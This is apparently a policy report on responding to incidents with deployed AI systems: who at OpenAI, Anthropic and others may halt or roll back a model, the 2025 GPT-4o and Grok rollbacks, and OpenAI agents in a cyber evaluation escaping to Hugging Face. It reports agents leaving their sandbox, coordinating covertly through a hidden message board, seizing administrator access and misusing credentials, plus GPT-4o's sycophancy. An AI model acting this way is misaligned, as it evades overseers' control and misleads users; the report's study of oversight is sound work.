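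A developer that hosts its own model can replace it without visiting each customer, though that would not undo what the customers' agents had already done. Releasing a new version to a small share of customers first would limit the damage, even if nobody noticed the fault for an hour, whereas a quick withdrawal depends on someone noticing it.

### When there is no intruder

SOC analysts would find the alert in the freight case familiar. CISA lists a mismatch between users and the credentials they use as a sign of lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from one system to the next. An analyst who saw the agent log in with the accountant's password would reasonably suspect that someone had stolen it.

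She would then block the accountant's account, check their laptop for malware and look for the attacker's way in. Blocking the account would help, but the other two steps would waste hours if the agent had found the password itself. The usual recovery could also fail. Responders normally restore a copy from before the intrusion, but if the fault is in the model, that copy will have it too.

The guidance only partly covers this situation. CISA's incident playbook applies to confirmed malicious activity and excludes incidents that seem to result only from unintentional behaviour. Nelson and colleagues use a legal definition of an incident that includes violations of security policy, which would cover an agent using a password without permission, but all their examples involve an attacker.

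To find the cause, the analyst needs the agent's instructions, the documents it read and a record of each tool it used. A standard SOC collects logins and network traffic, which show which systems the agent reached but not why. The customer or the developer may hold the missing records, and privacy rules may prevent the SOC from reading them without permission. A company should arrange that permission in advance as well.

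An analyst who knows that the agent belongs to the company may make the opposite mistake and dismiss odd behaviour as part of the job, because the agent has a valid account and an approved task. Odd behaviour is even harder to judge during a cybersecurity evaluation, where the model is supposed to attack systems. CISA asks teams that imitate attackers to coordinate with defenders so that defenders don't mistake the exercise for a real attack, but defenders can also mistake a real attack for the exercise. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge an alert from a cybersecurity evaluation, and they let the evaluation continue.

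SOC methods transfer best to the first few minutes of an incident, before anyone needs to know the cause. They are much weaker once responders must decide whether the model is safe to run again. At that point the safety team should take over the investigation, while the SOC keeps watching for an intruder in case the first explanation is wrong.

Everyone involved also needs to know which SOC is responsible. CMU/SEI describes a British university administrator who called an American response team at 9 a.m. his time, which was 3 a.m. theirs, because he was new and did not know that a British team served his university. The Americans helped him anyway, but the British team could also advise on local law. The freight company might have to choose between the developer's SOC, the cloud provider's and its own, so it should specify in its playbook which to call first.

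### Playbooks for AI incidents

Several groups want to fill these gaps. *AI Security Priorities*, which drew on a workshop and interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts, ranks incident response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness but not among its ten most important priorities. It counts misalignment, where a model pursues something its developers did not intend, among the incidents that existing frameworks largely don't cover.

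The agenda proposes different playbooks for different parties. A business that uses a model might disable the affected application and contact the provider. The provider might cut off a customer's access, restrict what agents can do, freeze fine-tuning (further training on new data), return to a saved version known to be safe, or retrain the model. The agenda also calls for tools to automate some of these responses and exercises to clarify who has the authority to decide.

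Advance permission should vary among these steps. An on-call engineer could pause one agent and save its state without asking, much as a SOC quarantines a file. Returning to an earlier version is also reversible, but it changes the service for every customer, so the playbook should require the incident commander's approval unless the harm is already spreading. Retraining takes too long to be an emergency measure, so the engineer does not need authority over it.

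Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, argue for AI-specific playbooks in critical infrastructure, such as power grids. They also want operators to judge AI systems partly by the delay between detection and containment. In their hypothetical example, an attacker tampers with a document source that an electricity company's AI assistant relies on. The assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and an operator under time pressure may accept it. A SOC might see nothing wrong, because an authorised employee would appear to be carrying out a routine procedure.

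Thapa and colleagues expect unclear responsibility between the electricity company and the AI vendor to delay the response further. The two could agree beforehand that the grid operator may disconnect the assistant at any time without consulting the vendor, as long as staff can still run the grid without it, which they would need to practise.

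## What AI companies have published about who decides

Before signing a contract, the freight company might want to know whether its developer's on-call engineer is allowed to stop a model at 2 a.m. without waking anyone for approval. It would naturally look in the developer's frontier safety framework, the published policy on how the developer will manage severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic explain in some detail who approves a new model, but they have published much less about who may stop one that customers are already using.

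### The versions in force in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier AI safety policy in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have adopted one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. SB 53, a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish theirs. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own policy, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines could discourage companies from stating precisely who may halt a model, since they could be fined for not following what they stated.

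Two documents apply at OpenAI. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI still describes the other, its *Preparedness Framework*, as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The second version of the Preparedness Framework came out in April 2025, and OpenAI was preparing another in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company was still classifying models under the Preparedness Framework on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

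Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and is voluntary. Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. That framework covers how the company assesses risks and responds to safety incidents.

### Who approves a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous capabilities and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions and "may reverse a decision or mandate a revised course of action", according to *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of a safety index in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies. OpenAI (2025) said in an update for the Paris AI summit that the committee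 may also delay a release. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary has its own oversight role for EU purposes.

The Safety Advisory Group probably understands a model's dangers better than anyone else in this process, yet it cannot withhold or withdraw a model by itself. That is defensible before a release, because the model stays unavailable while leadership considers the group's advice. After a release, the model keeps running while leadership deliberates, and a committee with the power to reverse a decision still has to hear about the problem, meet and agree.

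When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk during its release process, it records why, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. Responders could use those conditions as triggers for action during an incident. But for models under the EU's rules, OpenAI says that a serious change in the evidence leads to a new risk assessment and an updated report, not that anyone must restrict the model in the meantime.

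### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Safety Advisory Group drew much of its evidence from OpenAI's Preparedness team. In an early version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI assigned that team to research, monitor and forecast risks, report regularly to the group, and manage safety drills.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. On 18 August OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team and said that the research leaders for each risk all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Both sides accept that subject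 specialists now lead the work, so they disagree mainly about whether the team still exists.

TNW's main criticism is that no single team now has an overall view. Under the old structure, regulators, reporters and OpenAI's own staff knew which team was responsible for judging whether a model had become too dangerous. People inside the teams that ship the product now make that judgement. OpenAI had already dissolved two earlier safety teams and was streamlining ahead of a stock market listing, so critics have some reason to suspect that safety work lost out to commercial priorities.

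TNW also sets out a good case for the change. Colleagues can file warnings with a central team and then forget them, and the team's members may be far from the people who know the models best. Many security organisations have moved specialists into engineering teams for that reason. In early August, after the reorganisation, OpenAI slowed its next model because the model's cyber capabilities had reached a critical threshold. Someone at the company could therefore still slow a model, although OpenAI had not said who made the decision.

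The new arrangement may well be better in the first hour of an incident, because an engineer who sits near a cyber specialist can get an answer quickly. It looks weaker when an incident spans several subjects. An agent that takes a password and then hides its logs is both a cyber problem and a possible loss of control, and one person has to be responsible for the combined judgement. If Jain has that responsibility, the new arrangement is not much worse than the old one in such cases.

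The drills are a bigger worry because neither OpenAI's denial nor the newspaper's account, as TNW relays them, identifies who runs the drills now. OpenAI's governance framework doesn't clarify this either. It lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to the document, but Dylan Scandinaro, who ran the preparedness team, has moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

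### Anthropic's chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer and board

Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. Its experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any model development or deployment plans that depend on it. The RSO is the staff member responsible for carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

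Anthropic's decision-makers send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the company's directors. Both normally learn of it after the fact. Anthropic needs their approval only when its case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger competitors' models already pose. The trust can also demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

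Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The RSO approves decisions about models, reviews major contracts and rules on what the policy means. But Anthropic does not explain what happens if the RSO and the chief executive disagree. Before a release, a disagreement would presumably delay the model. During an incident, it could keep the model running if a halt requires both of them to agree.

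Staff who suspect a breach of the policy can report it anonymously to the RSO or to an executive who does not report to the RSO. If Anthropic confirms a breach that creates a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may tell the public. This disclosure rule covers some incidents, but not those in which a model does serious harm even though everyone at the company followed the policy.

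Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that a board member defended more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and that an executive saw little sense in one-sided commitments while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic (2026) has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate. This gives an engineer nothing to act on because it does not specify what would trigger a pause or name anyone to decide on one.

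In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised to develop internal safety procedures for incident scenarios. Version 3.4 does not repeat the promise, perhaps because Anthropic now deals with incidents in its compliance framework.

### When the model is already running

Waiting for evidence before a release poses little risk to the public, but during an incident the delay may itself cause harm. Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment on a risk report within 30 days, which is sensible for a periodic review but too slow for an incident. A reader could infer that whoever approves a deployment may also end it. In that case, only two people at Anthropic could withdraw a model, and both might be unavailable when an incident occurs.

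OpenAI has published more about live incidents. Its governance framework outlines how its internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan works. OpenAI may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a customer's complaint, a regulator or the press. Staff follow the plan to judge whether the event counts as an incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams then investigate, "take action to mitigate and contain incidents" if necessary, and look for the root cause. Afterwards, OpenAI works on longer-term fixes and holds a retrospective "if needed".

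OpenAI defines systemic risk in terms of severe harm, such as a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The plan also covers much less severe incidents. For example, the misuse of one password at a freight company could qualify as a safety incident.

The table compares OpenAI's governance framework with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The first row also draws on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. "Not stated" means the company gives no answer in the relevant document.

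| Decision or rule | OpenAI, May 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve a release | Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership decides, and a board committee can reverse the decision | Chief executive and RSO decide; the board and trust must also approve in some cases |
| Halt a live model | Not stated | Not stated |
| Contain an incident | Response teams may act, not just recommend; no named role | Not stated |
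| Roll back | Not stated | Not stated |
| Disclose | The company checks whether the law requires a report or other outreach is advisable; no named role | The company must tell the board about serious confirmed breaches of the policy, and may tell the public; no named role |
| Restore | Not stated | Not stated |
| Time limit | Legal deadlines for reports only | None for incidents |
| Drill | Not stated | Not stated |

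These gaps do not prove that the companies lack rules. OpenAI's internal plan may settle every row, and Anthropic covers incident response in its compliance framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from November 2026, also has a section on incident response and disclosure. OpenAI has also improved its ability to stop research jobs. According to its *Control Room*, it can do so within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, not counting the time taken to reach that decision.

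### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Outside reviewers compared the other large developers' frameworks in late 2025. The Future of Life Institute found that bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve response plans at Google DeepMind, and that the council periodically checks how staff carry them out. The institute relied on version 2.0 of the framework, which Google DeepMind had already replaced with version 3.0. Approving plans in advance could give responders what they need, as long as each plan specifies who may act on it.

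At Meta, a leadership team can approve or halt a release, or require more testing, but this power applies before the public has the model. The institute could not tell who belongs to the team. It also identified no oversight body in xAI's framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, Microsoft mentions a role close to that of a chief risk officer but does not describe it in detail.

Before SB 53 took effect, Future of Life Institute also looked for companies' frameworks for reporting serious incidents and found no information at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI has since described how it decides what to report. Google DeepMind did have a related policy, which says it "aims" to share relevant information with governments if one of its models reaches a dangerous capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. That wording doesn't commit the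 company to sharing anything. The policy also depends on a model's capabilities, so it might not cover a less capable model that had already caused harm.

### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, in answer to a questionnaire, that it can rapidly roll back model deployments around the world and can restrict functions such as tool use. It had used the rollback within the previous year, after an update made its GPT-4o model too flattering. OpenAI also described escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call staff in several parts of the company.

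That is good evidence of technical ability, since OpenAI had used the mechanism on a live product, and it suggests that people are on duty to respond. However, the published answer does not identify who may order a global rollback, so it is unclear whether an on-call engineer could start one or would have to wait for an executive.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave the most specific answer, though the institute found no public safety framework for it. Z.ai said that it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and that it had tested a full rollback in the past year, including for internal deployments. It also reported at least one full live drill, a named incident commander, a 24-hour duty roster, and a 24-hour line of communication with government agencies. The institute published no supporting evidence, so outsiders can't tell how well any of this works.

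Twelve hours would be far too long to leave the freight company's agent running, but it is more reasonable for a worldwide rollback, as long as the engineer can block that agent first.

### How the frameworks scored in December 2025

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, quoted the relevant passages, explained their reasoning and suggested improvements. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have scored 54%.

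The widest gap was in risk governance, which covers decision-making, oversight and audit. The median company scored 20%, but combining the best practices from all twelve would have produced 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may be easier to improve than risk analysis because companies can borrow from older industries instead of waiting for new science. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, though Anthropic scored 75% and Microsoft 25%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

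The finding most relevant to incident response is that most companies used discretionary phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. An engineer can't tell from this wording whether she has the authority to start a pause.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge may not match what companies do. They also acknowledge that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involved judgement. A company that keeps a good playbook private could therefore score lower than one that publishes promises and ignores them. The assessment also predates OpenAI's governance framework and Anthropic's rewrite of its policy. Their complaint about unclear vetoes still applies to version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which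 has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO.

### The 2023 proposal for deployment corrections

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien and colleagues had set out a more complete process with four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. During preparation, the developer decides who has the authority to make each kind of correction, so that responders do not have to argue about it during an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues also want a dedicated team to design and maintain the process, and developers to establish with customers beforehand that such restrictions are allowed.

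OpenAI's published account covers the second stage best, listing several ways to detect an incident and describing how staff assess it. For the third stage, it gives response teams the authority to contain an incident but does not specify who may order a halt or a rollback. The private plan presumably covers most of the preparation.

The account gives the least detail about recovery. OpenAI promises to address root causes but does not specify who must agree before a model returns to service. O'Brien and colleagues want some of their strictest rules at that point. Commercial pressure is probably also strongest then, since the emergency seems to be over and every further hour offline costs money.

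A policy on catastrophic risk may be the wrong place for an on-call roster. Anthropic makes a similar point when it says it wants to keep its policy focused on the most important measures and handle other obligations in separate documents. That is reasonable. The freight company only needs to know whether the developer will pause its agent without asking, and how soon someone with authority will answer the phone. The developer could put both in the contract.

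### Why companies keep the details private

Anthropic gives four main reasons for removing material from its public risk reports: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. These reasons would apply equally well to an incident plan. In 2024, Anthropic described its planned security measures only at a high level to avoid weakening its defences. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its incident protocols are "tailored to our operations and technology", so publishing them in full could reveal how its systems work.

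Companies have good reasons to withhold some details. An attacker who knew that five unexplained logins trigger an automatic block would stop at four. One who knew the duty manager's name could impersonate her, or distract her with a false emergency during the real attack. Companies may also have a more self-interested motive, because it is harder for a customer or a court to show that a company broke a vague rule.

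None of this justifies keeping secret which job has which powers. An attacker gains very little from learning that the duty manager may withdraw a model for 12 hours or that the safety team must approve its return.

When Anthropic redacts part of a public risk report, it discloses that the redaction exists and shares the full version with at least 200 employees. When outside reviewers examine the report, they comment publicly on whether the redactions were justified. Anthropic could handle the parts of its incident plan that need to stay private in the same way. An AI developer could also publish a delegation letter with blanks for the names, as FEMA does with its sample letter.

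## Two rollbacks of live chatbots: GPT-4o and Grok in 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, flattering toward users. That July, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, switched off its chatbot Grok on the social network X after Grok posted praise for Hitler. Both companies published accounts of what went wrong that are detailed enough to reconstruct most of the response, but not to identify who ordered it.

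### Why OpenAI released the update

OpenAI trains each ChatGPT update by scoring the model's answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April version combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its main score, which had limited sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or the user's own interests. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

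Most of the evidence before release was favourable. The model generally did well in offline evaluations, which OpenAI runs without real users. In a later A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. They were also more likely to come back every day, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. But some staff who had spent time talking to the model before launch reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

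It is unclear how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy did not explicitly come up in its hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI overrode a more precise warning than it later acknowledged. Either way, the testers had no measurements to support their concerns, because OpenAI's launch process did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

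OpenAI launched the model because of positive signals from users, and a week later it said this had been "the wrong call". The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it measured whether people liked the model. The fault was sycophancy, so a more sycophantic model could have scored higher.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. The safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company promised to also treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It also promised sycophancy tests, an early trial for volunteers before some launches, and public notice of even subtle updates. It did not specify whose impression is enough, or whether a tester can block a launch on her own authority.

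### Five days from release to reversal

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Staff watched usage and feedback for two days while users complained online. One user had mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential.

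By Sunday OpenAI knew that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the written instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation. Staff could do this quickly because it did not require replacing the model, but the flattery came from training, so the change reduced it without eliminating it.

OpenAI began the full rollback on Monday and took about 24 hours to complete it, to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. On Tuesday Altman posted that all free users were back on the earlier version and that paid users would follow, hopefully later that day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

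The technical work therefore took about one day of the five. Noticing the problem and deciding what to do took most of the rest. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update far sooner, but a crashed computer is easier to notice than an overly kind answer. OpenAI could perhaps have changed the system prompt on Saturday, when a mistake would have been easy to correct. Its account does not make clear how much its staff knew by then.

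### Sixteen hours of Grok on X

Anyone on X can type "@grok" in a post and get a public reply from the chatbot. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated some of the code that prepares those requests for the model. The update accidentally added old instructions that xAI had retired. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of the company's explanation.

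xAI found the responsible lines through ablations, experiments in which researchers remove parts of a system to see how its behaviour changes. It concluded that the lines had made Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and repeat whatever views were already in a thread, including hate speech. Musk similarly blamed the bot for being "too compliant to user prompts". That explains replies to people who were baiting Grok better than it explains the Nazi references that, as Engadget reported, sometimes appeared without prompting.

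Staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July. xAI switched off Grok's replies on X at about 3 p.m., about 16 hours after the update, citing increased abuse of the bot. Grok therefore kept posting for at least about three hours after staff noticed the problem. xAI said it began investigating immediately, but it could have stopped the replies first. If pausing the bot had been a pre-authorised action, any on-call engineer could have done it as soon as she saw one post praising Hitler.

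The halt affected only the bot on X, and xAI said the fault had not affected other services that used its models. The company deleted the old instructions and tested the fix by simulating the posts and threads that had triggered the replies. Grok then returned to X.

### A chatbot's account as the company's spokesperson

xAI made its first public statement through Grok's own account. That Tuesday the account posted that xAI was removing the inappropriate posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok could publish it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). It credited X's millions of users with helping the company to identify problems quickly. The full apology came from the same account late on Friday.

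This left readers unsure whether the company or the chatbot was speaking. Maginative wrote that the posts "appear to be an official statement from xAI". The developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the text at length and attributed it to "@grok, presumably trying to explain Mecha-Hitler", referring to a name Grok had given itself.

The confusion returned a month later, when X briefly suspended Grok's account. The company gave no explanation, so The Hill's *Grok account briefly suspended on X* (2025) quoted the bot, which repeated a claim about the reason from its deleted posts. An incident commander should publish statements somewhere the faulty system can't post.

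### How the two responses compare

| | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok, July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Usage data, internal signals and users' complaints, over a weekend | Staff saw the replies the next morning; xAI also credited X's users |
| Interim containment | New system prompt, with ChatGPT still running | Replies on X switched off |
| From start of release to first containment | More than three days | About 16 hours |
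| Time to reverse | About 24 hours once the rollback began | Not stated |
| Detailed public explanation | 2 May, three days after the rollback | 11 July, three days after the halt |

Grok's replies were public, so a stranger could see the fault and report it. ChatGPT's conversations are private, so OpenAI depended more on user feedback. Thumbs-up ratings are a poor way to detect flattery, since the people it affects most may be the most satisfied. Complaints from users who hated the new version were probably more useful than the average rating.

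xAI also had an easier decision. People could still use X without Grok's replies, so a halt cost little. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and shutting it down over a weekend to stop it complimenting people would have been out of proportion. Changing the prompt first and the model second was a sensible order.

Changing instructions quickly is risky, though, because a few lines of text were enough to cause the Grok incident. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to make Claude Code, its programming tool, less wordy, then withdrew it four days later because the quality of the code had suffered. Anthropic now requires every change to the system prompt to pass a broad set of tests, according to The Decoder. A company with that rule needs a shorter set of tests for emergencies, so that an engineer trying to contain an incident doesn't have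 to wait for the full set.

xAI's explanation was more exact about the cause, because it quoted the faulty lines. OpenAI revealed more about its own judgement, including the warning it had overridden. Its first post had been "relatively thin", in the view of Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, but the second reminded him of a good report on a service outage.

### Who gave the order

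Both companies used "we" in their accounts instead of naming who made each decision. OpenAI wrote that "we decided to launch" and "we took immediate action", and xAI wrote that "we disabled" Grok's replies. OpenAI did not mention its Safety Advisory Group or its board's safety committee in either post, so it is unclear whether they took part in the decisions or knew about them.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. His product team had come to treat the share of users who returned each day or week as an important measure of success. The reporters do not say that he personally approved the launch or ordered the rollback, which they attribute to "the company". On Monday the teams that work on ChatGPT gathered in an improvised war room. That suggests OpenAI had not set up a command structure for this kind of incident, though it may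 have had one that the reporters did not hear about.

The accounts also leave out whether anyone wanted to act sooner. At OpenAI, an engineer might have proposed a rollback on Saturday and had to wait for an executive. At xAI, staff could have spent the hours between noticing the replies and stopping them on diagnosing the problem, finding someone with authority, or arguing about whether to stop at all. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, so other companies can't learn much from the delay without knowing which is true. Neither company identified who approved the return to service.

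Companies have a legal reason to leave out names, since what they say about an incident can be used against them in court. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" as evidence against the company. Companies could still give job titles, as in "the duty manager ordered the rollback at 9 p.m."

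### What a rollback cannot undo

Tuesday's rollback could not undo decisions users had already made, such as quitting a job on Saturday because ChatGPT called their business plan brilliant. Willison told Fortune (2025) he worried that people might make "meaningful life decisions" on advice meant only to make them feel good. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how many people did so during those five days. To reach them, it would have had to warn users individually about the answers they had received, and neither post mentions doing that.

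Copies of a model's output also survive a rollback. xAI could delete Grok's posts from X but not the screenshots people had taken. Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdoğan, and fixing the instructions did not end that dispute. Old output can also affect later responses within the product. If a user continues a conversation after a rollback, the restored model normally receives the earlier messages, including the flattering ones, and may continue in the same manner.

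A company will face more pressure to keep a harmful version the longer it stays in service, because customers may come to rely on it. The freight company might have rewritten its agent's instructions to suit a newer model, and the older one could then match invoices less accurately. The April update was live too briefly for much of this to happen, but GPT-4o itself had been ChatGPT's default for more than a year when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that experts agreed GPT-5 was safer, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October Altman was ready to accommodate them. That month Turley warned staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and the company set a goal of raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year.

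### When the earlier version is no safer

OpenAI returned users to a version from late March that it called GG internally. Altman had publicly described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. The rollback therefore removed the worst of the flattery, but hundreds of millions of people were still using a model with a milder form of it.

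Rolling back to an even earlier version might not have solved the problem either. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, blame GPT-4o's sycophancy in part for his death. According to Fortune (2025), they are suing over conversations that began in September 2024, months before GG existed. Tech Justice Law Project alleges that Altman overruled his safety team before GPT-4o's original release and squeezed months of testing into a week. No court had ruled on these claims when the families filed them. But OpenAI had no sycophancy test, so it lacked routine measurements showing which earlier version was safe.

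Instructions that xAI had already retired caused the Grok incident. An engineer who deliberately restores last year's settings in response to an alert could also bring back faulty instructions.

A responder also has to know which change to reverse. In early 2026 Anthropic made three changes that affected different groups of Claude Code users at different times. Together the changes looked like a general decline, and at first neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problem. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March and reversed the last of the changes on 20 April.

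Sometimes the problem is in the product's basic design. In January 2026 xAI restricted Grok's image generation to paying users after people used it to make sexual deepfakes without the subjects' consent. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the restriction was "a blunt instrument" that left the underlying problem in place, because paying users could still make the images.

Before each release, a developer can prepare for some of this by choosing a fallback version and keeping it ready to run. When a new fault appears, the safety team should test the fallback for it while the on-call engineer contains the harm. If the fallback has the same fault, the incident commander can still use it temporarily, with tighter instructions and a deadline for replacing it.

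## OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026: when responders could have stopped the test

A developer can face a serious incident with a model it has never released. In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to find the limits of its models' abilities, and no customer was using the agents.

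OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold once it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, so the agents' behaviour is a poor guide to what the freight company should expect. But in an incident, the company would face almost the same problem as the responders, who had to interpret an ambiguous alert, decide whether to stop the test, find out which outsiders the agents had reached, and approve a restart.

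The fullest account of their decisions is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. CrowdStrike helped validate its main findings, but the outside investigators METR and Redwood Research examined only 7 to 13 July, at OpenAI's request (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The public therefore has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of what its staff knew and did before 7 July.

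### Two early warnings

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared software service to exchange notes with other agents. The team also saw agents reach the internet without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI does not identify the team or explain whom the team told, what it did next, or whether it had the power to stop the work. The agents kept exchanging messages in June.

The team probably didn't need to halt anything at that point. Closing the agents' route to the internet and telling the security staff what to watch for might have been enough. But someone had to recognise that odd behaviour in a research system was worth reporting. OpenAI now says weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs helped cause the incident.

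The second warning came on Saturday 27 June, when a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted responders to suspicious network activity in the research environment. They traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the shared service as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff then "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required".

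This was the clearest chance to stop the test, because the responders had correctly identified the evaluation and knew that its agents were communicating through a channel nobody had given them. They may not have known how much access the agents had gained. The day before, agents had obtained administrator-level access to the shared service, but OpenAI first mentions responders finding evidence of this on 5 July.

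Their advice is easier to understand because agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack computers. Even so, the responders could have contained the agents without ending the evaluation, for instance by cutting them off from the shared service. OpenAI doesn't mention taking any such step on 27 June. It took the service offline eight days later, after the agents had overloaded it.

### The outage and the restart

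The service failed late on Saturday 4 July. While restoring it on Sunday, responders found an unauthorised user account and other changes, which together showed that agents had taken administrator-level control. They opened a security incident, took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On Sunday and Monday, OpenAI blocked the route the agents had used and rebuilt the service. It told the software's maker about the flaw on Monday 6 July.

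These responders clearly had the authority to contain an incident, and they used it the same day. They followed roughly the usual steps a security operations centre takes after a break-in. But those steps are designed for an intruder from outside the organisation, and here the intruder was an AI system that OpenAI was about to switch back on.

On 5 July, the leaders of detection and response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' messages mattered, although on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier. OpenAI does not explain why the finding did not reach them. A different shift may have been on duty, or the staff who found the board may have closed their ticket after deciding that no halt was necessary. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the board, so the responders removed it without knowing what it was.

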